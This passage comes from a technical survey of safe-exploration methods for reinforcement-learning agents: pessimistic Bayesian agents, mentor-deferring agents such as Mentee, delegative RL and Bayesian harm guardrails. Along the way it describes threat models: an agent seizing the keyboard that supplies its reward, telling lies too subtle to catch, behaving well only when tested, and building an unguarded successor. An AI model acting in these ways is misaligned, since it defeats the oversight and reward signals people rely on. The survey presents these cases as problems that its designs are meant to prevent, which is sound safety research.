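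Cohen and Hutter say the factor $w(\mu)$ is less of a problem than it looks. The mentor could control the agent for a long initial period, and the agent could then use its updated weights as a new prior, which might give $\mu$ much more weight. If $w(\mu)$ rose from 0.01 to 0.5, the permitted $1-\beta$ would become 50 times larger, or about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. But the factor of about a million that comes from describing the event would remain. The mentor's demonstrations can't reduce it, because they don't change the ratio of the weights on $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ unless the mentor causes $E$.

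*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a safety bound that no longer depends on the complexity of the true environment. The agent maximises expected value, but its candidate environments may predict a large negative reward $-L$, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel action and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls too low. Suppose the candidate that contains the trap predicts $-10$ at every step after a pull. At $p = 0.1$, pulling has value $0.9 - 0.1 \times 10 = -0.1$ and inspecting still has value 0.855, so the agent refuses to pull but still has a reason to inspect.

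### The coin-flip example

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether a pessimistic agent becomes indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approaches 1, and found a simple case where it doesn't. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. They proved that at every $\beta$, with probability 1, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half.

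The proof uses the fact that the agent's value eventually comes to at least match the mentor's, which is 3/4. If the agent alternated between tails and heads, starting with tails, its value at a discount factor of 0.9 would be

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma} \approx 0.737$$

This is too low, so after choosing tails, the agent has to choose more heads than tails over some stretch of the next few dozen steps. For this discount factor, the steps of the proof imply that the agent chooses heads at least 51% of the time in the long run.

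Let $E$ be the event that an outside observer, comparing a fair coin with a slightly biased one, becomes 99% sure of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, $E$ would probably never happen. With the pessimistic agent, $E$ happens with probability 1, even though the theorem applies to that agent. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not restrict the mentor's actions. With $\beta$ close enough to 1, the observer must usually reach 99% certainty on one of the mentor's own flips. The agent can thus bring a situation close to something unprecedented, which an ordinary action by the mentor then completes.

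The departure is welcome here because heads gives more reward and the mentor was wasting half its turns. The agent outperforms the mentor using only actions the mentor would take, although the mentor would almost certainly not produce the same pattern of actions.

### Tampering with reward

Cohen (2023) argues in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners would, under several assumptions, have both the incentive and the ability to interfere with the process that provides their reward. Pessimism may remove that incentive.

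Suppose people judge an agent's work and type its rewards on a keyboard. Two candidate environments fit the data equally well. The reward depends on how satisfied the people are in one and on which keys are pressed in the other. An agent that believes the second has a reason to take control of the keyboard and to stop anyone from taking it back.

Suppose ordinary work is worth 0.7 in both candidates, while seizing the keyboard is worth 1 if only the keys matter and 0.1 if satisfaction matters. With a weight of 0.8 on the keyboard candidate, seizing the keyboard has an expected value of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so an agent that maximizes expected value seizes it. A pessimist with $\beta = 0.95$ has both candidates in its set, so it values seizing the keyboard at 0.1 and chooses ordinary work, which it values at 0.7.

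This needs far less pessimism than the theorem does. The satisfaction candidate only has to stay in the set, and its weight relative to the keyboard candidate doesn't change as long as the people type what they mean. But every typing mistake is evidence for the keyboard candidate. If mistakes push the satisfaction candidate's weight below 0.05, the pessimist drops it from the set and seizes the keyboard too.

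*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later essay by Cohen, applies the same reasoning to lying. If every lie in the agent's training data was caught and punished, the most probable candidate may predict punishment only for lies that people can recognise. Another candidate that fits the data predicts punishment for every lie. A pessimistic agent that considers this candidate has no reason to try a lie too subtle for anyone to notice.

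Cohen and Hutter present the keyboard argument as motivation and don't claim to have settled the matter. They add that, in the spirit of pessimism, one should take its worrying half more seriously and demand more rigour from its reassuring half.

### An agent that always defers

If a designer raises $\beta$ high enough to rely on the theorem, the agent may never act on its own. Every action is unprecedented at first, even a cautious one, so each has a look-alike environment in which it leads to ruin. If the set contains all of these environments, every plan has a worst-case value of 0 and the mentor has to choose.

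The mentor's actions gradually rule out the look-alikes. Suppose that for each $n$ the class contains a copy of the true environment in which playing safe for the $n$th time gives reward 0 forever, and that this copy has $1/(1000\,n(n+1))$ times the true environment's weight. Together the copies start with a thousandth of the true environment's weight, and after the mentor has played safe $N$ times, the remaining copies have $1/(1000(N+1))$ of it. If there are no other candidates and the agent trusts no other action, it starts playing safe on its own only when the remaining copies have too little weight to stay in its set. This takes 999 demonstrations with $\beta = 1 - 10^{-6}$ and about ten million with $\beta = 1 - 10^{-10}$.

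Cohen concedes in the announcement that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. In a comment on the announcement, Rohin Shah thought people underrated the idea that safety might largely require AI systems to avoid drastic actions in new situations. But he doubted that a method that uses no information about human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

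Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would be useful because people often fail to notice patterns that, given what they have seen, are 99% likely to be real. An agent with $\beta = 0.99$ would exploit these patterns and so outperform a human mentor, which an imitator of the mentor might never do. This is plausible, but for the 20-bit event above, the safety proof requires $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-10}$, and people probably overlook far fewer patterns that their own experience establishes with that much certainty.

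Cohen's essay adds that if pessimism hampers an agent too much, the failure is at least graceful rather than catastrophic. That is true if the mentor is always available and can take over safely. A surgical robot doesn't fail gracefully if it stops halfway through an operation and nobody is ready to continue.

### Harmless novelty

The theorem doesn't distinguish between dangerous and harmless events. A look-alike environment in which sending a thousandth email ends all reward has about as short a description as one in which pulling the lever ends it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent won't do either for the first time on its own. It also won't take an unprecedented action in an emergency, even if no familiar action would help.

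An agent runs out of simple events it has never seen before extremely slowly as it gets older. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. New events with short descriptions therefore keep occurring, much as self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

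Cohen's essay offers two replies. One is to choose a lower $\beta$, so that the set excludes elaborate superstitions, such as the essay's example of a world in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This works only if the real dangers are simpler to describe than the superstitions, and a danger that nobody has foreseen may well be complicated.

The other reply is to make the agent pessimistic only about a few selected questions, such as "am I telling a lie?", and risk-neutral otherwise. Such an agent could take the ferry. But the designer then has to say which questions matter and provide data about them, whereas the theorem was attractive mainly because nobody had to describe the danger in advance.

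### Harm with a precedent, and harm the class can't detect

Once $E$ has happened and the agent has received some reward afterwards, $\mu_E$ is refuted and the theorem no longer covers $E$. For example, if the mentor once drove too fast through a village and hit nobody, "driving too fast through a village" has a precedent. "Doing so for the second time" is a new event with a slightly longer description, so a very pessimistic agent would want to see more examples. Still, each time the mentor speeds through a village without hitting anyone, the agent has less reason to avoid doing the same. The theorem assumes nothing about the mentor's goodness, so it protects people only from harms that the mentor avoids.

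The class must also contain $\mu_E$, so a program must be able to recognise $E$ within the class's limits on time and memory. Because the program has to check for $E$ at every step, Cohen and Hutter require each check up to step $t$ to take at most about $1/t$ of the time the class allows for the first $t$ steps. Cohen writes in the announcement that a designer who can't define the catastrophe needs only an upper limit on how hard it is to recognise, and can then choose a large enough class.

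This is most difficult for delayed harm. Suppose an action today causes a catastrophe in ten years. By then, the agent's latest action may have nothing to do with it. Cohen points out in the announcement that taking an action with at least a given probability of eventually causing a catastrophe is itself an event, which happens when the agent acts. The theorem covers that event if the class does. But even if recognising a catastrophe when it happens takes little computation, recognising an action that will cause one in ten years requires predicting ten years of consequences, and the programs in the class may not have enough time for that.

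## Asking a mentor when uncertain

An agent that is too cautious to pull the lever gets no evidence about what pulling it does, so it needs evidence from someone who knows more about the lever.

In the designs below, the agent can ask a mentor, who follows some policy $\pi^m$. When the agent asks, the mentor chooses the action, and the agent sees and can learn from both the choice and what follows. If the mentor pulls the lever, the rewards show whether the lever is good. If the agent is sure that the mentor never walks into a trap, it knows that the lever is good as soon as it sees the mentor reach for it.

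An agent that always asked its mentor would do as well as the mentor but never better, and it would take up all of the mentor's time. Designers therefore want the agent's probability of asking, $\theta$, to fall towards zero while its performance stays at least as good as the mentor's.

### Asking in proportion to what there is to learn

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues built as an alternative to reckless exploration, has two sets of beliefs. One is the usual set of weights $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$ on environments. The other is a set of weights on policies the mentor might be following, which Mentee updates only on steps where the mentor acts. Let $\mathrm{IG}_m(h)$ be the information it expects to gain about both if the mentor takes over for $m$ steps after history $h$. Mentee asks with probability

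$$\theta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m \ge 1} \frac{q_m(h_{<t}) + q_m(h_{<t-1}) + \dots + q_m(h_{<t-m+1})}{m^2(m+1)}, \qquad q_m(h) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\eta\, \mathrm{IG}_m(h)}{m}\right)$$

leaving out terms that reach back before the first step. The constant $\eta$ sets how inquisitive it is. The sum covers periods of every length because some facts only show up after the mentor has acted for several steps in a row, and the terms for earlier histories keep the probability up while such a period is under way. On all other steps, Mentee follows the Bayes-optimal policy.

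Suppose Mentee faces the lever, can't inspect it and gives the trap a probability of 0.6. It thinks the mentor is equally likely to pull the lever or play safe. Letting the mentor act for one step would reveal which kind of mentor it is (1 bit) and has an even chance of revealing what the lever does (0.97 bits), so Mentee expects to gain about 1.49 bits. With $\eta = 0.1$, it asks at the first step with probability 0.08. If the mentor then plays safe, Mentee knows that this mentor never pulls, so it expects to learn nothing more from asking and stops, although it is as unsure about the lever as before.

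In general, Mentee's requests fade for the same reason as BayesExp's exploration. Its priors have finite entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so it has a finite amount to learn. If the entropy is 20 bits, the expected number of requests worth at least 0.1 bits each is at most 200 under Mentee's own beliefs. In the true environment with the true mentor, dominance limits the expected number to 200 divided by their joint prior weight, which is 20,000 if the weight is 0.01.

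This makes $\theta$ tend to zero. If the expected gain from $m$ steps with the mentor exceeded some fixed positive level infinitely often, Mentee would have at least some fixed positive chance of asking for all $m$ steps each time. Its expected total information gain would then be infinite, which is impossible.

Once there is almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, Mentee's predictions about the mentor's policy are accurate over any fixed number of steps. So are its predictions about its own policy. It picks the policy it expects to earn more, so if its horizon is bounded, then with probability 1

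$$\liminf_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^{\pi^M}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^m}_\mu(h_{<t}) \right] \ge 0$$

where $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy. Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and may do better. The theorem gives no rate, and "from the same position" matters, because inside a trap the mentor would do no better than Mentee.

Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee is safe only when it explores. If the probability of the trap were 0.3 instead of 0.6, Mentee would still have an 8% chance of asking at the first step, but otherwise it would pull the lever itself, because pulling would have the higher expected value.

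### Mentee in the maze

Mentee ran in the same 10 by 10 mazes where Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explored until they fell into traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise walked at random. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start, and each gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time. Mentee's beliefs covered $15^{100}$ possible mentors, one for each way of assigning a set of permitted directions to every tile, and it stored these beliefs tile by tile.

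Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and the three other agents, and it deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Its probability of deferring fell slowly, and it took a while to return to a dispenser after the mentor led it away, which Cohen and colleagues attribute partly to the approximate planner.

Mentee unsurprisingly beat both a mentor who walks at random and agents that had no access to the mentor's knowledge of the traps. The mentor helped by walking on tiles, which showed Mentee that those tiles were safe. Mentee doesn't infer that a tile is dangerous when the mentor walks around it, because it treats its beliefs about the mentor and the maze as independent. It stays off unvisited tiles because its prior gives each one a probability of 1/4 of being a trap. An agent in a trap loses 30 per step, so the expected loss is 7.5 per step, far more than a dispenser can give. A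 Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior and no mentor should therefore stay on its first tile. The experiment didn't include such an agent, which would have shown how much the mentor helped.

### Asking when the mentor might do better

Cohen and Hutter use a different test for their pessimistic agent. At each step the agent draws one environment $\hat\nu$ and one model of the mentor $\hat\pi$ at random from its beliefs, and compares two values:

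$$X_t = V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat\nu}(h_{<t}), \qquad Y_t = \max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

$X_t$ is what the mentor would earn if both guesses were right, and $Y_t$ is the agent's own worst-case value. The agent asks the mentor for help when $X_t > Y_t + Z_t$, where $Z_t$ is a random positive margin, for example a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. It also asks whenever $Y_t = 0$.

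In the lever example with $\beta = 0.95$ and $p = 0.1$, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, which it gets by playing safe. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.4 to a mentor who pulls at once and 0.6 to one who always plays safe. It draws the good environment together with the pulling mentor with probability 0.36. In that case $X_t$ is 1, which exceeds 0.5 by more than the margin with probability 0.25. No other draw leads to a request, so the agent asks with probability $0.36 \times 0.25 = 0.09$. If the mentor pulls a good lever, the agent gets a reward that it would always have been too pessimistic to try for alone. If the mentor plays safe, the agent rules out the pulling mentor, never asks again and does exactly as well as its mentor.

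The margin has to be random because a fixed margin would let the agent ignore any smaller advantage the mentor had. With this margin, the agent responds to an advantage of 0.01 about once in 200 draws.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's from the same position, for every $\beta$ below 1, and that $\theta$ tends to zero. Suppose the mentor would do better by some fixed amount infinitely often. The true environment and the true model of the mentor never lose all their weight, so the agent keeps drawing them and keeps asking. It sometimes asks for $k$ steps in a row and so learns what the mentor achieves in $k$ steps. Any advantage it still overlooks must then lie more than $k$ steps ahead, where discounting shrinks it to at most $\gamma^k$. This holds for every $k$, so the mentor's fixed advantage can't persist.

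The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are in their respective classes. It also assumes that the true rewards stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent's worst-case value is zero only finitely often. The proof does not give a rate.

The mentor ensures that the agent performs well enough. Safety comes from the agent's pessimism, which keeps it from causing unprecedented events.

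### Delegating actions that may be unsafe

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent learns about danger from the mentor's choices. The agent has a list of $N$ hypotheses, each of which pairs an MDP with a policy for the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. All the MDPs share the same finite set of states. Under every hypothesis, the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it takes the best long-run action with probability above some $\varepsilon$.

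The agent divides time into episodes. At the start of each one, it samples a hypothesis and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If so, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor. It also removes every hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\delta$, since otherwise a very unlikely hypothesis could make it delegate forever.

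Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about the lever: either it is good and the advisor pulls it a fifth of the time, or it is a trap and the advisor never pulls it. When the agent draws the good environment, its plan is to pull the lever, but the advisor would never do so if the lever were a trap, so the agent delegates. If the advisor pulls the lever, the agent learns that it is safe. Each time the advisor doesn't, the odds of the good environment fall by a fifth. With $\delta = 0.01$, the agent gives up on the lever after 21 such delegations.

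The number of delegations is limited for much the same reason as in Mentee's case. The agent delegates only when its remaining hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do, so each delegation yields on average at least a fixed amount of information, roughly proportional to $\delta\varepsilon$. The total information it can gain is at most its initial uncertainty, $\ln N$.

Kosoy's guarantee is stronger than Mentee's in two ways. It measures regret from the start, so falling into a trap counts in full, and it compares the agent with the best possible policy instead of the mentor's. With suitable settings, the regret is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer divides the bound on regret by ten and multiplies the bound on delegations by only ten. The advisor can be much worse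 than the agent becomes, and can even act at random if no action is dangerous.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true pair must be one of the $N$ hypotheses, and the designer has to set the parameters in advance for a particular discount factor. The bound on regret also grows at least like $N^{1.5}$, so doubling $N$ nearly triples the bound. And because the agent drops unlikely hypotheses, there is a risk of up to $\delta(N-1)$ that it drops the true one, after which it might take the action the advisor was avoiding.

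### Asking in unfamiliar states

All three of these agents have to compute a Bayesian posterior, which is rarely possible for a large class of environments. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need one. It observes the full state $s$, a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and asks the mentor when $s$ is far from the earlier states it has asked about.

This works only if experience carries over between similar states. Let $g(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in state $s$. Plaut and colleagues assume that for some constant $L$ and all states $s$ and $s'$,

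$$\left| g(s, \pi^m(s)) - g(s, \pi^m(s')) \right| \le L\, \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

so that doing in $s$ what the mentor did in a nearby state $s'$ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in $s$. They call this local generalization. Their example is a spot on an X-ray, where a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot is probably also right for one of 3.1 mm.

This assumption alone is not enough. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that for any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps, there are environments where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. Each wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but the danger adds up.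 With $L = 1$, a million steps and 10,000 sections, an agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and has about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

The mentor's policy therefore has to be learnable. Plaut and colleagues assume that it belongs to a known class of policies with limited complexity by a standard measure. For some measures, they also need the states to be somewhat random, so that an adversary can't choose each one exactly. They then build their agent by three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

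The construction starts with an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's action and sees the correct answer at every step. The first reduction lets it see the answer only on a random share of steps, which increases its expected mistakes in inverse proportion to that share.

The second adds the possibility of catastrophe. The agent follows the learner's prediction only if it has already asked for help in a state within distance $\varepsilon$ and the mentor chose the same action there. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Under this rule, a mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of catastrophe.

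The third reduction extends the result to MDPs with traps. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately, and each mistake can only slightly change the probabilities of the states the agent reaches. The expected loss over $T$ steps is at most about $T$ times the bound from the second reduction.

In one dimension with $T = 10^8$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, with $\varepsilon$ set to $10^{-4}$. The total added risk is about 0.01, so it loses about 1% of the reward, and it asks on about 1% of steps. In general, both the regret and the number of requests grow like

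$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

again up to constants and logarithms. This was the first proof that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor, with ever rarer requests, in an MDP with traps and infinitely many states. Kosoy's agent has only finitely many states, so given enough time it could ask about every one.

The rate is very slow in more than a few dimensions. With ten dimensions, the same formula takes $10^{44}$ steps to fall to 1% of steps. Plaut and colleagues expect that some initial recorded data could help a lot, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with requests. They also assume that the agent can measure the distance between states perfectly, and compare this to a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Their agent doesn't learn from rewards, so it can't work out when its mentor is wasting them.

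### Rates for a Bayesian agent

The agent with the golden handcuffs, whose candidate environments may predict a reward of $-L$ (unrelated to the constant above), provides a rate for the Bayesian approach. Ebtekar and Cohen give it several mentors. It defers to one for a single step whenever the best value it expects is $-1$ or less. At step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, it also starts a longer period with a randomly chosen mentor. These periods slowly lengthen. With a discount factor of 0.9, they take up at most about a third of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion.

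On all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, the agent's value comes close to that of its best mentor or exceeds it. The comparison is again from the agent's current position. The expected number of requests prompted by low value is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma} \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

For $L = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a prior weight of 0.01, the upper limit is about 460 requests. But $L$ has to be at least about a million to keep the agent from being the first to cause an event that takes 20 bits to describe, and this raises the limit to 48 million. The agent may ask far less often than the limit allows.

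| Agent | Assumption about the mentor | Performance | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Policy is in the agent's class | At least the mentor's, from the current position | Probability tends to 0, no rate |
| Pessimistic agent | Policy is in the agent's class | At least the mentor's, from the current position | Probability tends to 0, no rate |
| Kosoy's agent | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Near the best possible, from the start | Grow like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ |
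| Plaut and colleagues' agent | Policy is learnable and carries over to similar states | Near the mentor's, from the start | Grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Golden handcuffs | A fixed set of mentor policies | Near the best mentor's or better, from the current position | Grow like $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithm |

### Training agents to ask

Other researchers train agents to judge when to ask, without a guarantee. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study agents that train without access to the expert and must then decide when to hand over control in changed environments. They released a benchmark with simulated experts for comparing methods.

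*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether AI agents ask a person for help when a database or programming task is ambiguous. Agents that had a tool for asking still failed when they didn't notice the ambiguity or didn't act on it. Rewarding well-aimed questions in training made agents ask more necessary questions and fewer unnecessary ones, and they completed more tasks. Training on database tasks alone improved their questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that knowing when to ask is partly a general skill. But an action with an unknown and irreversible effect may not give the agent a visible sign that it should ask, as an ambiguous request does.

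### Whether the mentor is safe

All these designs pass the mentor's mistakes on to the agent. Suppose a mentor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each time it acts. If the agent defers on 6.7% of 10,000 steps, the mentor acts 670 times, and the chance that the mentor causes at least one disaster is 49%. Asking less often therefore protects people as well as saving the mentor's time. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is no such mentor, it may be better not to build the system.

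A mentor can be safe without understanding every danger. For example, a technician who always starts a plant by the usual procedure may never have thought of opening three valves in a different order, and may not know that doing so would burst a pipe. As a mentor, the technician chooses the actions and so never opens the valves in that order, but a technician who could only veto the agent's actions would let the pipe burst because they wouldn't recognise the danger. Cohen and colleagues accept that a veto is better when the supervisor can recognise risky actions, since it interferes less with a capable agent, but they expect that people often can't do this in complex environments.

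A mentor who unknowingly avoids a danger protects the agent only if the agent treats that avoidance as a reason for caution, and Mentee doesn't. If its environment models predict a high reward for opening the valves in the unusual order, it will open them that way, however many times it has watched the technician do something else. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't, because it hasn't ruled out the candidate environment in which this order ends all reward. Kosoy's agent delegates to the advisor as long as, under some remaining hypothesis, the advisor would never use that order. The agent of Plaut and colleagues asks for help unless the technician has done the same thing in a similar state.

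A mentor's habits may also be safe only in the situations the mentor normally gets into. The technician's usual procedure might be dangerous in a plant that the agent has run its own way for a month. Kosoy rules this out by assuming that the advisor acts safely in every state, including states no advisor would have reached alone. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers still have to find out how feasible it is for a mentor to stay safe in situations that other policies' actions have created. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

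## Bounding the probability that one action does harm

A person with a veto can stop only the dangers they recognise. Bengio and colleagues propose giving the veto to a program that keeps a Bayesian posterior. Another system chooses the actions, by any method. Before each action takes effect, the program estimates the probability that it will do harm, and rejects it if the estimate is above a limit $C$. This kind of filter, called a guardrail, uses the posterior to evaluate single actions and does not make plans.

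Suppose three theories fit the observations so far. A theory here is a candidate environment that also gives each action a probability of harm.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.60 |

The average is $0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.6 \approx 0.13$, and the highest estimate is 0.6. If $C$ is 0.2, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action and one that uses the highest estimate rejects it. If the third theory is true, the average is less than a quarter of the real risk. If the first is true, the cautious guardrail blocks an action with a 1% risk.

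Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote gives the wrong answer if the right member is in the minority, while acting on the most worried member's estimate is always safe. But a large committee will nearly always have a member who expects disaster, so the guardrail needs a rule for deciding which theories are plausible enough to consider.

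Each action needs checking because nobody can test a system in every situation beforehand. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes advance tests as spot checks and worries that an AI system could recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

### What counts as harm

Harm is an event $H$ that either happens or doesn't, and $\nu(H \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ is its probability under theory $\nu$ if the agent takes action $a_t$. In an MDP, the guardrail can compute this from the possible next states:

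$$\nu(H \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} T_\nu(s' \mid s, a)\, P(H \mid s')$$

Harm is separate from reward, so a guardrail can reject pulling the lever that drains the village's wells, however much reward it gives, if drained wells count as harm. The designer doesn't have to write an exact rule for this, because each reading of vague instructions can be a separate theory. But the guardrail does need some source of information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave building that source to future work.

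The formula counts only harm in the next state. Suppose an action starts a fire that takes three steps to reach the village. The guardrail gives that action a harm probability of zero, and by the time its estimates rise, rejecting actions may no longer help. A designer can define $H$ to include later consequences, but then every theory must also predict what the agent will do in the meantime.

### The bound for independent data

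The easier case is a set $D_t$ of $t$ independent observations from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability:

$$\tilde\nu = \arg\max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}}\; w(\nu \mid D_t)\, \nu(H \mid a)$$

In the example the products are 0.005, 0.006 and 0.12, so the guardrail picks the third theory and estimates the risk at 0.6. If the weights were 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, it would pick the first theory and estimate the risk at 0.01.

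Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, there is a number $N$ such that for every $t \ge N$ and every action $a$

$$\mu(H \mid a) \le \tilde\nu(H \mid a)$$

The proof relies on the fact that, with enough independent data, the true theory becomes the most probable one and stays there. From then on

$$w(\mu \mid D_t)\, \tilde\nu(H \mid a) \;\ge\; w(\tilde\nu \mid D_t)\, \tilde\nu(H \mid a) \;\ge\; w(\mu \mid D_t)\, \mu(H \mid a)$$

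and dividing by $w(\mu \mid D_t)$ gives the bound. The first step holds because no theory has more weight than $\mu$, and the second because $\tilde\nu$ has the highest product.

The theorem gives no value for $N$, and the guardrail can't determine from its data whether it has reached $N$. Before then, the bound can fail. For example, the true theory might have a weight of 0.01 and give a harm probability of 0.3, while a rival has a weight of 0.99 and gives a harm probability of 0.01. The guardrail would then pick the rival and underestimate the risk by a factor of 30.

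After step $N$, the most probable theory is the true one, so its estimate would be exactly right and caution would be unnecessary in the guardrail. Before then, the cautious choice is useful because its estimate is never lower than that of the most probable theory and is sometimes much higher.

### The bound for a continuing history

In a single continuing history, the true theory may never become the most probable one. But, by the supermartingale result, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that its weight never falls below $\delta\, w(\mu)$. When this holds, so does the following bound, at every step and for every action:

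$$\mu(H \mid h_{<t} a_t) \;\le\; \frac{\sup_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}}\, w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \nu(H \mid h_{<t} a_t)}{\delta\, w(\mu)}$$

This bound is usually too weak to be useful. If the true theory started with a weight of 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound for the example is $0.12 / 0.02 = 6$, which is no help because probabilities never exceed 1. With 1,024 theories that start out equally likely, the denominator is about 0.0001, so the guardrail could show that an action's risk is below 10% only if every theory with 1% of the weight gave the action less than a 0.1% chance of harm.

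Bengio and colleagues get a much better bound by ignoring the weights of the theories that are plausible enough, and taking the highest harm probability among them. They rank the theories by posterior weight, $\nu^1$ being the most probable, and keep each one that has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything above it:

$$\mathcal{M}^\alpha_t = \Big\{ \nu^n : w(\nu^n \mid h_{<t}) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\nu^m \mid h_{<t}) \Big\}$$

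In the example, the second theory has $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ of the combined weight of the first two theories, and the third has 0.2 of the combined weight of all three. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the set contains only the first theory and the estimate is 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it also contains the second, and the estimate is 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it contains all three, and the estimate rises to 0.6.

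The guardrail becomes more cautious as $\alpha$ falls, while the pessimistic agent becomes more cautious as $\beta$ rises. Their sets of theories can also differ a lot in size. With 1,000 equally likely theories, the pessimistic agent needs 951 for their combined probability to exceed $\beta = 0.95$, but the guardrail's set contains only 20 at $\alpha = 0.05$.

The main theorem requires

$$\alpha < \delta\, w(\mu)$$

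If this holds, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

$$\mu(H \mid h_{<t} a_t) \;\le\; \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\alpha_t} \nu(H \mid h_{<t} a_t)$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight always stays above $\alpha$. When it does, the true theory is always in the set, because the sum in the set's definition is never more than 1. The highest estimate in the set therefore can't be lower than the true probability.

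With 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta = 0.1$, $\alpha$ must be below $0.1/1024$, or about 0.0001. The set therefore starts with all 1,024 theories, and the guardrail rejects an action if any one of them gives it a harm probability above $C$. A theory leaves the set only when its weight has fallen to about a tenth of its initial value. This assumes that the true theory is among the 1,024.

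The $\delta$ covers the whole time the guardrail is in use, but $C$ applies to each action separately. Over $n$ actions, the chance of any harm can be as high as $\delta + nC$. To keep $nC$ at or below 1% over 25 actions, the designer would need a $C$ of at most 0.0004.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a game with ten slot machines, or arms, that lasts at most 25 steps. Each arm has ten features, each present or absent at random. A hidden random list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features present in it, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists, so each guardrail has 1,024 theories, one of which is true.

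The game explodes and ends if a single reward exceeds a threshold of about 4.1, the expected average reward of the best arm. At this threshold, pulling an arm with an average reward of 2 has about a 2% chance of causing an explosion. The chance rises to 14% for an average reward of 3 and 46% for an average reward of 4. The agent favours arms that it expects to give high rewards, so it tends to choose the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

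They ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several values of $C$. An episode also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm.

| Guardrail | Estimate it compares with $C$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | The true probability of harm, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no deaths at low $C$, many at $C = 0.1$ |
| Average | The average over all theories | No deaths at low $C$; at higher $C$, frequent deaths and generally less reward than with the true theory |
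| Bound for independent data | Harm under $\tilde\nu$ | About as conservative as the credible set with low $\alpha$ |
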